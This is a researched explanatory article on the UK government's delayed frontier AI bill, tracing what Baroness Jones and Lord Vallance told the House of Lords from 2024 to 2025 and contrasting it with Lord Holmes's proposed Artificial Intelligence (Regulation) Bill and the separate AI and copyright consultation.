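# Baroness Jones of Whitchurch on the UK's delayed frontier AI bill

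## What did the government promise, and who answered for it in the Lords?

In July 2024, the British government promised a frontier AI bill, a law for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Labour, under Keir Starmer, had just won a general election after fourteen years of Conservative rule. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a small number of companies build. The bill's name is descriptive because the planned law had no official title. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AI policy. Two of its ministers, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch and Lord Vallance of Balham, sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, and took peers' questions about what the law would contain and when it would arrive.

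### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour first made the promise in its election manifesto. In the chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, the party pledged to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

Labour's manifesto promised "binding" rules, rather than another voluntary agreement, for a "handful of companies". It gave no date and did not spell out what the companies would have to do. A manifesto has no legal force, but by convention peers do not vote down a government bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto pledge.

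The government writes the King's Speech, which the monarch reads aloud, to set out the laws ministers plan for the coming session of Parliament. According to the official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), King Charles told both Houses on 17 July 2024 that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which was meant "to place requirements on those working to develop" the strongest AI models.

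This wording is weaker than the manifesto's and weaker than that of the sentences around it. In the sentence before, the government "will legislate" on workers' rights, and in the one after, ministers "will introduce an English Devolution Bill". The published text gives the name of a bill in square brackets for both of those commitments but not for the AI one. "Seek" promises only an attempt to establish legislation, and "appropriate" leaves ministers free to decide what kind, including, on a fair reading, a few clauses in some other bill.

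The briefing notes support this. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), a document of about a hundred pages that the Prime Minister's Office published on the day of the speech, has an entry for each planned bill but none for an AI bill, even though the King had alluded to such a law. It does include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a Digital Information and Smart Data Bill, which the King hadn't mentioned, so officials weren't just listing the bills he had named. They probably left out an AI bill because nobody had one ready to describe.

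AI does come up elsewhere in the notes. Starmer wrote in the introduction that the government would harness AI "as we look to strengthen safety frameworks". A line under the Product Safety and Metrology Bill mentions keeping pace with technologies such as AI, but that bill dealt with the safety of goods on sale, not with how companies develop models.

Outside observers read the speech in much the same way. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 40 bills in the speech and its notes, the most since 2005. None of those listed in its *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* is an AI bill. Reuters reported in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". The technology news site UKTN (2024) said the speech did not make the explicit commitment to an AI bill that people had expected.

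Naming an AI bill in the 2024 King's Speech would have made the promise only somewhat firmer. As the Institute for Government explains, a government does not have to introduce every bill it proposes in a King's Speech, and it may introduce others. Boris Johnson's government introduced the Northern Ireland Protocol Bill a few weeks after a Queen's Speech that had not included it. Ministers could therefore still introduce an AI bill after leaving it off the 2024 list. The speech mainly gives the public a standard for judging what the government does in the session. Sessions usually last about a year, but this one lasted almost two. There was no speech in 2025, and the next was on 13 May 2026, according to the dates in the Institute for Government's *King's Speech*. Until then, ministers had no new speech in which they would have to repeat the promise or visibly drop it.

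The government's language became firmer within nine days of the King's Speech. On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State at DSIT, made a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024), and Jones made the same statement in the Lords that day. Kyle wrote that the King's Speech had set out the government's "intention to legislate in line with our manifesto commitment", which went further than the King's own words. He treated "this legislation" as settled, describing what it "will" do, and promised to launch a public consultation on the proposals "shortly".

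### Why only the frontier developers

The choice of target is easiest to understand in light of the arrangements Labour inherited, which the law firm Pinsent Masons described before the election. The Conservative government had left the uses of AI to each sector's existing regulators, who applied the powers they already had, guided by a common set of principles. A medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medical devices. For frontier models, the government relied on voluntary commitments from the leading developers, under which the AI Safety Institute would test new systems before the public could use them.

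Regulators with legal powers already oversaw hospitals and banks that used AI, but companies that trained frontier models were accountable for the safety of those models largely on a voluntary basis. Labour proposed to legislate for these companies and leave the existing regulation of AI use in places like hospitals and banks unchanged.

Kyle had made the argument in opposition, around the time of Rishi Sunak's AI summit in late 2023. He said the most powerful models, left unchecked, could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. He wanted developers to report when they intended to train models beyond certain capabilities, to test those models for safety under independent oversight, and to protect them with tight information security. A sector regulator is badly placed to enforce such duties because it deals with a model only once someone has put it into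 a product. Edwards and Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, also cited Kyle's February 2024 plan for a statutory code on sharing test data.

In office, Kyle added an economic reason. His July statement was mainly about growth. He had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan for spreading AI through the economy, and he cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5 percent a year. New rules for every firm that used AI would have conflicted with that aim, so the proposals would be "highly targeted". They would create no new rules for users of AI and would concentrate on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". Kyle also expected them to help developers by ending uncertainty about what the law would require.

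Labour's own manifesto chapter weakens this reasoning. It describes regulators as "currently ill-equipped" to cope with fast-changing technologies, which often do not fit inside any one industry. That makes it awkward for Labour to leave most uses of AI to those same regulators. The party's remedy was administrative and did not need an AI law. A Regulatory Innovation Office would help regulators update their rules and co-ordinate with one another.

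The only institution Kyle named in connection with the bill was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government set up in 2023 and ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The DSIT minister Feryal Clark told MPs in a written answer that its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute's staff research those risks and their possible effects, and develop ways to reduce them.

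The Institute did this work without an Act of Parliament behind it. Ministers could redirect or close it by their own decision, and its change of name in 2025 needed no vote. A statutory footing means that an Act sets out what the body is for, so a later minister who wanted to abolish it or take away its functions would normally have to go back to Parliament. Kyle presumably meant this when he promised the Institute "a permanent remit". A remit does not in itself provide funding or powers, and nothing in Kyle's statement would have let the Institute examine a model against the developer's wishes. Such a power would have had to come from the requirements on companies, and Kyle left the details of those requirements to the consultation.

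### Jones, Vallance and a brief that neither of them held

Margaret Jones took on the technology brief late in her career. She was a trade union official, and from 1994 director of policy and public affairs at UNISON, the public service union, before she joined the Lords in 2006. In opposition she spoke for Labour on culture, then education, then for nearly seven years on the environment. UK Parliament's *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* lists her as shadow spokesperson for science, innovation and technology from 27 October 2023 to 5 July 2024.

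Three days before that post began, Jones pressed the Conservative government on AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the official record. She had read reports that ministers wanted technology companies to agree to voluntary guidelines at Sunak's summit, and asked why the government was "not seeking more robust systems of oversight and regulation" when the dangers were so high. The minister replied that nobody was advocating unregulated AI, and that the voluntary agreement was an American one which still needed "to be codified to make it non-voluntary". Within a year, Jones was answering such questions for the government.

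Baroness Jones was a minister from 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025, holding three jobs at once. At DSIT she was *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety*, the most junior of the three ministerial ranks. The government's page for the post lists ten areas of work, including online safety, digital markets, technology investment and the National Data Library, but not AI regulation. Her first interview in the job, UKTN's *Tech minister on regulating Big Tech and tackling online hate* (2024), covered social media companies, the dominance of the largest technology firms and the growth of the industry outside London.

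Her second job was at the Department for Business and Trade, as *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Legislation)*, where she handled "business policy in Lords legislation". Her third was as a government whip, with the title Baroness in Waiting. Whips in the House of Commons mostly manage their own party's MPs, but Lords whips also speak for the government in the chamber, so Jones spent a good deal of her time explaining policies that other people had made. The Lords Whips' *Government Whips in the House of Lords* describes the work as answering questions, responding to debates and taking legislation through the House.

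AI regulation belonged to Feryal Clark, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government from 2024 to 2025, whose brief also included the AI Security Institute. Clark was an MP, so someone else had to answer questions on AI regulation in the Lords. The government's list of ministerial responsibilities from the second half of 2024 names two DSIT spokespeople in that House, Vallance and Jones, without dividing subjects between them. For business and trade it names only Jones.

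Vallance was more senior than Jones and far better known. According to *Lord Vallance*, the government's biography, he worked in medicine and drug research before serving as the government's chief scientific adviser from April 2018 to April 2023. He became *Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation* in July 2024. His duties covered research funding, life sciences, quantum technology and the new Regulatory Innovation Office, but again not AI regulation. He stayed in government until 22 July 2026, ten months longer than Jones.

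Jones and Vallance both spoke on the frontier AI bill on behalf of a colleague in the Commons. It is easy to credit Jones with Vallance's words, especially his replies to Lord Holmes of Richmond. Holmes is a Conservative peer who wants one AI law for the whole economy and introduced his own bill for it in November 2023 and again in March 2025. Vallance answered most of the questions Holmes tabled on the government's plans.

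### What a minister's answer commits the government to

A peer who wants to ask an oral question tables the wording in advance, so civil servants have time to draft a reply. The minister reads out that reply, often just a few sentences long. The peer who tabled the question then asks a supplementary question, and others around the House follow with their own. The minister has no notice of these and answers from a briefing folder and memory. Jones's question of October 2023 was a supplementary. Answers to supplementaries can reveal more than the prepared reply, but they are also less carefully worded, so it would be unwise to read much into a single adverb.

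Written answers are more careful than spoken ones. A peer submits a question, officials draft the response, the minister approves it and Parliament publishes it. Clark's answer on the AI Security Institute took three days. Nobody can follow up on the spot, so a peer who gets an evasive reply has to table another question and wait again. Ministers use written statements to make announcements on their own initiative, commonly with the same text in both Houses, as Kyle and Jones did on 26 July 2024.

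A minister answering in the Lords speaks for the whole government. Peers address their questions to "His Majesty's Government", and an answer from Jones on AI stated government policy just as much as one from Clark would have. The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct, requires ministers to give Parliament accurate and truthful information and to correct errors at the earliest opportunity. So a minister who tells peers that the government intends to legislate must be describing a real intention.

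The code does not require the government to keep to its stated intention. An answer in the Lords creates no legal duty to introduce a bill, and the government can change its policy the following week without having misled anyone, provided the answer was true when the minister gave it. It does risk embarrassment, because peers can later quote the answer from Hansard, the official report of what members say in Parliament.

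DSIT's ministers also could not decide alone when a bill would appear. Parliament has limited time for government bills, and in 2024 Lucy Powell, the Leader of the House of Commons, was responsible for delivering the legislative programme and chaired the cabinet committee on legislation. Jones and Vallance could tell peers what their department wanted to bring forward, but they could not promise parliamentary time for it.

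## What did Baroness Jones say the bill would do, and when?

Jones's first statement to the Lords on the frontier AI bill, listed by UK Parliament as HLWS24, was a copy of Peter Kyle's written statement of 26 July 2024. Both ministers promised to consult "shortly" and gave an assurance that users of AI would face no new rules. They said they wanted to hear from the AI industry, academics and civil society. They did not say in which month the consultation would open, or how long after it a bill would follow.

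### The questions of 30 July 2024

Four days later Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer and former schools minister, asked what plans the government had to regulate AI. In her prepared answer, Jones said the government "will establish legislation" that would set targeted requirements for a handful of companies and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. She added that ministers would "consult publicly on the details of the proposals before bringing forward legislation". Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces the whole exchange from Hansard.

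Jones attributed all this to the King's Speech, although the King had said only that ministers would "seek to establish" a law. She said the bill would follow a consultation, but dropped the word "shortly", which she had used the week before. She did not say what the law would require, such as whether companies would have to test their models or report them to the Institute, nor how the government would decide which companies it covered. That gave peers little to question her on, and most asked about something else.

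In his own follow-up on deepfakes in elections, Knight asked whether ministers would extend regulation to political advertising, as a Lords committee had recommended in 2020. Jones pointed to an existing taskforce and joint unit that guard elections against interference, and to the Online Safety Act, which obliges social media platforms to remove illegal disinformation. She said the government was "still assessing the need for further legislation". She promised nothing new and did not connect the subject to the frontier AI bill.

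Lord Clement-Jones, who speaks for the Liberal Democrats on technology, asked whether the government's "planned AI legislation" would protect people from live facial recognition, as the EU's rules do. In live facial recognition, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Jones replied that each country had to decide this for itself and that data protection, equality and human rights law already applied in Britain. She then said that the question of whether the law protected privacy well enough "will come forward when the future legislation is being prepared". This committed the government to considering facial recognition while it drafted the bill, but not to any particular safeguard.

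Lord Holmes asked about musicians, writers and artists whose work developers were using to train AI without permission or payment. "Surely it is time to legislate", he said. Jones answered that a fair balance would need engagement and consultation, and that this was "one of the things we will do when we consult on the new legislation". This was her biggest addition that day to the government's published plans, because neither Kyle's statement nor her own had mentioned copyright. She said the government would consult on the issue, but didn't say that the bill would cover it or which side the government favoured.

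Lord Evans of Weardale, a former head of MI5 who had also chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, was concerned that officials' use of AI to make decisions could threaten objectivity and accountability. He asked whether ministers would consider those risks as they moved towards regulation. Jones agreed that the risks were real, but also pointed to the benefits of AI in detecting breast cancer. She told Evans that peers would debate the issue "in more detail when the draft legislation comes before us". Strictly, draft legislation is a text that ministers publish for comment before they introduce a bill, but Jones was replying without a script and may have meant the bill itself. Either way, she assumed that peers would see a text.

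Viscount Camrose had been the minister for AI until the election and now led for the Conservatives. He asked what the government thought of the gap in AI investment between Britain and the EU countries covered by the AI Act, and of Meta's decision to pause some of its AI training because of that law. In her narrowest description of the bill, Jones replied that the EU had passed "comprehensive legislation", whereas Britain wanted a "highly targeted" law about the "safety risks" of the most powerful models. She called co-ordination with the EU, the United States and other allies critical to making the measures effective, but did not say whether Britain would wait for any of these allies.

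Lord Hannett of Everton, a former leader of the shopworkers' union, was the only peer to ask for a timeline, "if possible". He also raised job losses. Jones talked about people who had been sacked by computer, sometimes wrongly, and said the planned data bill would "hopefully pick up some of those issues". She did not address the timeline, and Hannett's was the last question.

The next day Jones gave a written answer, HL152, to a peer who had asked on 18 July how the government would stop regulation from harming innovation. In the answer, available on Parallel Parliament, she returned to the manifesto's wording and promised "binding regulations on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The rest closely follows Kyle's statement, including its claims that the law would strengthen public trust and boost business confidence. Jones did not mention the consultation or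 give a date, and again did not say what the companies would have to do.

### How targeted was "highly targeted"?

These answers are hard to reconcile. On 26 July Jones had told peers in writing that the proposals would avoid new rules for those using AI. That group includes police forces that scan crowds with facial recognition and government departments that use software to help decide benefit claims. If the written statement was right, the bill could contain nothing on either subject. Yet she told Clement-Jones and Evans that both would come up alongside the legislation.

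She said that an issue would "come forward" and that peers would "debate" it, as ministers often do out of courtesy to a questioner, but she never told either peer that the bill would regulate these things. A narrow bill would have left little room for the debate. Amendments in the Lords have to be relevant to the bill, and a clause about police cameras has no obvious place in a law on how a few companies develop their largest models. Evans could reasonably have left the chamber expecting an opportunity that the bill, as Jones described it to Camrose minutes later, would not have given him.

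Copyright is a harder case. The companies that train frontier models copy books and recordings on the largest scale, so a bill aimed at a handful of firms could have required them to disclose what they copied without placing a duty on users. But that requirement would have had little to do with the "safety risks" that she told Camrose the bill was about, and if it covered only the largest developers, artists would have had no remedy against smaller ones. To settle copyright in this bill, the government would have had to widen either the bill's purpose or the list of companies it covered.

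The simplest explanation is that in July 2024 the government had decided what the bill would target and very little else. Baroness Jones described that target consistently in her scripted remarks, but in unscripted replies she went beyond it each time a peer raised a harm it didn't cover.

### Copyright gets its own consultation

By November Jones was speaking about copyright as a separate problem. On 11 November Clement-Jones asked whether "any future AI legislation" would require developers to record what they train their models on. According to Parallel Parliament (2024), Jones replied that two other ministers, Feryal Clark and Chris Bryant, had held round tables with both industries and were looking for a way forward. She neither accepted nor rejected the duty. When the Earl of Devon, an intellectual property lawyer, asked whether the courts could resolve the question, she said that they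 took too long and that ministers wanted an answer which "does not require the long legislative process". In July, by contrast, she had told Holmes that copyright would form part of a consultation on a new law.

Eight days later, Jones opened the second reading of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the main debate on a bill's principles. This was the data bill she had mentioned to Hannett, under a new name. Baroness Kidron, Viscount Colville and Lord Stevenson asked how and when the government planned to regulate AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), Jones replied that the government was "committed to establishing appropriate legislation" for the companies building the most powerful systems, and would work with industry, civil society and experts "before legislation is drawn up". She said she looked forward to updating the House "in due course".

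The government was still committed to legislating, but two things had changed since July. "Consult publicly" had become "work with", and ministers can work with experts in private without publishing anything. If they still had to do that work before anyone drafted the legislation, there was no text four months after Baroness Jones had spoken of draft legislation coming before peers. Ministers usually say "in due course" when an event has no date.

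The data bill partly addressed Hannett's question. Jones explained that people would have the right to be told when a computer alone had made a significant decision about them, to challenge it and to have a human intervene, and that token human involvement would not count. The same clauses would give workers clearer safeguards but also let organisations, including employers, use automated decisions in more circumstances. Ministers had therefore used a bill other than the AI bill to deal with one of the harms that peers raised in July.

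On 10 December, Holmes was still waiting for a date. In the committee stage of the data bill, he said he was delighted to hear the minister tell the committee "that the Government are coming forward with an AI Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall and Lord Holmes of Richmond* (2024). He asked if she could say whether peers might see the bill or the consultation "before Santa" or after. He spoke of "tempting her", so he meant Jones, not Lord Vallance. This is secondhand evidence of what Jones had said, and Holmes badly wanted such a bill, so he may have made her sound more definite than she was.

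The consultation that the government opened before Christmas, on 17 December, covered only AI and copyright. Vallance announced it in the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024). The government's preferred option would have let developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. What Jones had told Holmes in July was now out of date, because copyright had its own consultation and the one on the frontier AI bill, which was supposed to include copyright, had not begun. At question time on 27 February 2025, Jones urged peers to await the outcome of the copyright consultation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

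On 10 April 2025, Jones answered a written question (HL6242) from the Labour peer Baroness Griffin of Princethorpe about the government's plans for an ethical framework for AI. Jones said that AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its maker claims, was "crucial", and that her department had developed a self-assessment framework called AI Management Essentials to help businesses manage AI responsibly. Her full answer, available on Parallel Parliament, mentions no law, planned or otherwise. That omission shouldn't be given much weight, because Griffin had asked about ethics across the economy, which the frontier AI bill was never going to cover. Still, Jones offered nothing stronger than a self-assessment tool, which businesses can ignore.

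### Calls to legislate during the data bill

By then, peers were trying to legislate through the data bill. Kidron, a film director who sits as a crossbencher, wanted AI companies to reveal which copyright works they had used, because owners can't enforce their rights without knowing what was copied. On 12 May 2025, the Lords backed amendments that would have required this disclosure and given the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, powers to enforce it, according to *AI and Copyright* (2025), a briefing by the law firm BCLP. MPs removed the amendments, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth for the next month.

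Knight, who had asked the opening question in July 2024, said on 19 May that the creative sector's trust in the government had "collapsed" because the consultation had preferred the wrong option. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) shows that he did not think the data bill itself harmed artists, but that he thought they no longer believed ministers' reassurances. This made Jones's job difficult, because she had mostly reassurances to offer.

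On 2 June Kidron proposed a milder amendment, which would have required the government to publish a draft bill on transparency within three months of its promised report on copyright and AI. Jones instead offered concessions on the report, which Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) sets out. The report would come within nine months of the data bill becoming law, not twelve, and would also cover models trained abroad and who should enforce the rules. If it was not ready in six months, ministers would publish a progress report. Jones refused the draft bill because it would "prejudge and pre-empt" the process. About 11,500 people had answered the consultation, and she asked what peers would say to them if Parliament had already written the outcome into law.

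Kidron reminded her that Labour had seen it differently in opposition. In January 2024 Jones had hoped that another bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". No consultation was under way then, so Jones could say that circumstances had changed. But the government had changed them itself by launching a consultation that already named its preferred option.

She made her case again on 4 June, in the debate published as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). She said that any legislation peers required now, "whether a draft Bill or regulations", would lead to laws unfit for purpose. She also complained that Kidron's amendment would take a long time to implement, since it would take effect only after the government's own proposals. These objections are in tension, because a draft bill due after the report could hardly pre-empt the report's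 timing. It would still have fixed the subject in advance, which was the stronger part of her argument. Peers voted against her by 221 to 116.

On copyright, Jones planned to consult, report and then bring forward "legislation that both Houses of Parliament can have confidence in". She had also promised to consult before legislating on frontier AI. Officials were already reading thousands of responses to the copyright consultation, but ministers had still not opened the one on frontier AI.

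### "More comprehensive" legislation

On 11 June, in the debate that ended the argument over the data bill, Camrose said it was "very disappointing to read" that the planned AI bill would be at least a year late. Jones neither confirmed nor denied the delay. She told peers that the government was "looking at the case for more comprehensive AI legislation" to carry out its manifesto commitment, and that she expected any such law to address what AI meant for the creative sector. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

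Eleven months earlier, also in reply to Camrose, Jones had used "comprehensive" to describe the EU's approach, in contrast to the planned British bill. Now the British law might be comprehensive too, and it might again include copyright, which had been moved to a separate consultation in December. The commitment had weakened as the scope grew. "We will establish legislation" means that there will be a law, while a government that is "looking at the case" for one may decide against it. Jones did not say that the narrow bill was still certain and only the additions were in doubt, though her words could be read that way. The manifesto commitment she cited covered a handful of companies and did not require a comprehensive law.

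Lord Forsyth of Drumlean, a former Conservative cabinet minister, then asked why ministers would not take a power that allowed, but did not require, them to make transparency rules later. Jones's argument about prejudging did not apply to such a power. She replied that the government's existing powers were "sufficient to enable us to enact the regulations" when the work was finished.

This was wrong, and she corrected it within the week. Regulations are secondary legislation, which ministers can make only if an Act has already given them the power. In *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth*, dated 16 June, Jones (2025) accepted that no Act gave the government a specific power to make transparency regulations. She had meant that the government could introduce primary legislation, a new bill, for Parliament to consider. She apologised for the confusion and placed a copy of the letter in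 the Libraries of the House.

The correction was prompt and clear, but it removed the reassurance. Forsyth had learned only that ministers could introduce a bill, which any government can do. By the time he had the letter, the Lords had given way. On copyright, the data bill kept only a duty to publish an economic impact assessment and the copyright report within nine months, as Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* explains. Statutory rules on transparency would therefore need a new Act, and the government was still considering the case for the only general AI law Jones had mentioned.

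On 13 June, two days after the data bill debate, Jones answered for the government on a report by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee about helping AI and creative technology firms to grow. Her long speech, in Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2025), was mostly about money, including pension funds, the British Business Bank and an extra £1 billion for computing power. In a short passage on regulation, she said that the government recognised "the importance of getting the regulatory framework right, especially around copyright", but had made no decision on copyright policy. She said that working groups from both industries would meet, and that transparency mattered but ministers had to develop it within a "balanced package" so that Britain did not become "uncompetitive in AI development".

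She did not mention the frontier AI bill or the comprehensive law she had raised on the Wednesday. The debate was about investment, and a minister with dozens of points to answer will leave things out. But she did discuss AI regulation, in front of Holmes and Clement-Jones among others, without mentioning the companies that build the most powerful models.

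## What did Lord Holmes propose instead, and how did the government respond?

Lord Holmes wanted one law for every business that develops or uses AI in Britain. The bill he introduced on 22 November 2023 has nine clauses and is about five pages long. Its text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, defines AI as technology that interprets data in a way meant to approximate "cognitive abilities" and then makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. This definition covers programs that rank job applications as well as frontier models.

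### The bill, clause by clause

Clause 1 would oblige ministers to create an AI Authority. The Authority would make sure that regulators took account of AI, keep their approaches consistent and look for gaps between their responsibilities. It would also review whether laws such as those on consumer protection could cope with AI. It would not license models or replace any existing regulator. At second reading Holmes denied that he wanted a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). Ministers could dissolve the Authority by regulations if both Houses agreed.

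Holmes took the main principles in Clause 2 from the Conservative government's white paper of March 2023: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. He added that AI should be inclusive by design and that any burden on business should be proportionate to the benefits. But the clause's only legal duty is on the Authority, which "must have regard to" the principles, so nobody could take an employer to court for breaking them.

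Clause 3 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a business runs a small-scale test of a product with real customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator pioneered these in 2016, and Holmes said that more than 50 jurisdictions had copied the idea.

Clause 4 would require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI officer, responsible for keeping that use safe, ethical and unbiased. Companies would also have to report on their AI under the Companies Act. Holmes said that someone in a start-up could take on the role alongside other work. But the clause does not exempt small firms, so he was relying on the proportionality principle to protect them.

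Clause 5 mattered most to artists. Anyone training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they had used, and assure the Authority that they had informed consent. Suppliers would have to label products that involve AI, and businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems. The clause would also let ministers treat consent as implied unless the owner opted out, which is close to the opt-out the government later preferred for copyright.

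Clause 6 would have the Authority run a long-term programme of public engagement. Holmes said this was probably the most important clause, arguing that people will not trust a technology if nobody has asked them about it. The remaining clauses cover definitions and powers, including a power to create offences and fines.

Much of this would have depended on ministers. The bill says that they "must" make regulations to set up the Authority, require AI officers and enforce transparency, but it gives no deadline, so a government that disliked the Act could have delayed the regulations.

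### The job applicant

Holmes's examples show how far his bill was from the government's. *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) describes eight cases, including a recent graduate who keeps applying for suitable jobs and never gets an interview. The graduate suspects that the software sorting the applications is discriminating, but does not know how to appeal. Holmes cites a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped in 2018. The tool had learned from years of male-dominated hiring and marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities.

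A frontier AI bill would not help this graduate. Recruitment software need not use a frontier model, and ministers had promised no new rules for users of AI, which includes employers. Even if the software ran on one of the most powerful models, the law would have covered the model's safety, not decisions about who got an interview.

Under the Holmes bill, the employer would have an officer whose duties included preventing discrimination, and auditors could check the system. If no regulator was responsible for AI in recruitment, the Authority's gap analysis should show that.

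The graduate would still get less from the bill than Holmes's rhetoric suggests. Under clause 5, labels would go to "customers", and the customer for recruitment software is the employer. The bill itself also doesn't give applicants a right to an explanation or human review. The data bill offered more here, through its right to challenge automated decisions. Holmes's bill offered general oversight of employers, which could catch a biased system before any single applicant had the evidence to complain.

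### Camrose refuses and Labour applauds

The Conservative government did not support the bill. At second reading on 22 March 2024, Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, expressed "reservations", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). He preferred a co-ordinating unit inside DSIT to a statutory Authority. He thought it was too soon to require AI officers, even for the most capable systems, and that labelling technology was not ready. He more or less agreed on sandboxes, and said that the government was paying four regulators to pilot a joint advice service.

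Camrose disagreed with Holmes largely about timing, though his tone implied a wider disagreement. He expected that the government would eventually have to place a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles. That duty would be stronger in one respect than Holmes's clause 2, because it would bind the regulators themselves. He also thought every country would need to legislate once it understood the risks of the most capable systems.

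No peer tabled an amendment, so on 24 April the Lords skipped the committee stage, when they would have examined the bill line by line. The bill passed its third reading on 10 May. Lord Leong, for Labour, said that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation" and that his party supported "the principles behind the Bill".

Leong's statement stopped short of promising a bill like Holmes's. He had just repeated Kyle's argument about the dangers of "the most powerful AI models", and he also said that the purpose, form and extent of regulation needed further debate. He did not endorse the AI Authority, and the new body he promised was the Regulatory Innovation Office. Although he used the word "urgently", the government's bill was delayed.

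### The second bill

The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon wrote in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that it was the same as the 2023 version. Computing reported in *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* that Holmes was worried the government was backsliding on AI safety.

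This time it got no further than first reading, a formality without debate. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) gives 4 March 2025 as the date of its last activity. It lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026. Ministers normally give the government's view of a private member's bill at second reading. The 2025 bill never had one, so Labour never formally replied to it.

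The government's position has to come from other exchanges. When Holmes asked on 29 April 2025 whether there would be cross-sector legislation that year, Lord Vallance answered that the government remained committed to "bringing forward AI legislation" and was still refining its proposals (Hansard, 2025). Jones gave the fullest answer five weeks later, in debate on a bill about another subject.

### Jones's reply of 5 June 2025

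While Jones was taking the Employment Rights Bill through the Lords in her business and trade role, Holmes tabled amendments to it on AI at work. Several closely resembled his own bill. Hansard's *Employment Rights Bill* gives her reply in full.

| Holmes's amendment | Clause in his bill | Jones's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 289: principles for AI at work | 2 | Agreed that AI needs ethical use and redress, but said data protection law already has safeguards |
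| 290: AI officers | 4 | Answered together with 289, without mentioning officers |
| 291: records of training data, and audits | 5 | The data bill was already dealing with this, and a report would follow |
| 292 and 293: control over workers' data | 5, in part | Workers may not be free to refuse consent to an employer, so the law should not rely on it |
| 294 to 296: automated decisions | None | Existing law and the data bill have safeguards, so a ban is unnecessary |
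| 298: a regulator for AI in recruitment and employment | 1, but for one field | Existing regulators know their own sectors best |

Jones had a good point about consent, since an employee who depends on a manager for wages is in a weak position to say no. It was also reasonable to avoid arguing about copyright on two bills at once. Her reply on recruitment was weaker. She cited the previous government's guidance, which employers could ignore, and research on AI's effects on the labour market by the AI Security Institute and a central risk team, neither of which would take up a rejected applicant's complaint.

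She then gave the government's general position. Existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use", where a business uses it. Separately, ministers were developing "highly targeted" proposals on the most powerful systems, and would make clear who was responsible for complying with any new rules. That position is hard to reconcile with the "more comprehensive" legislation she mentioned to Camrose six days later.

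Lord Clement-Jones called Jones's response probably the most comprehensive statement of the government's intentions on AI regulation that he had heard in that Parliament, according to Hansard's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025). He also thanked her for the assurance of an "imminent consultation", but Jones had said "in due course". She was talking about plans for AI and surveillance in the workplace, so her remark was not a promise of the consultation on frontier AI.

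In *Amendment 148*, a speech on his website, Holmes objected that ministers had ruled out a single AI law in favour of dealing with each field separately, then told peers that each particular bill was the wrong place for AI. Jones's reply fitted that pattern. She said the government had kept its plans for AI at work out of the Employment Rights Bill to allow time for consultation. Holmes tried again on 21 July with an amendment on AI officers, which he said he had taken largely from his own bill (Hansard, *Employment Rights Bill*, 2025).

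### One law or many regulators?

Holmes's best argument is that people encounter AI in many parts of life and nobody is responsible for all of them. Someone might deal with AI at a benefits office and a bank in the same week and have different rights in each. Businesses that sell to several sectors have a similar problem. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued in 2026 that lawyers' worries about AI, such as bias and confidentiality, are the same as everyone else's, so one set of principles should guide every sector, with adjustments where necessary.

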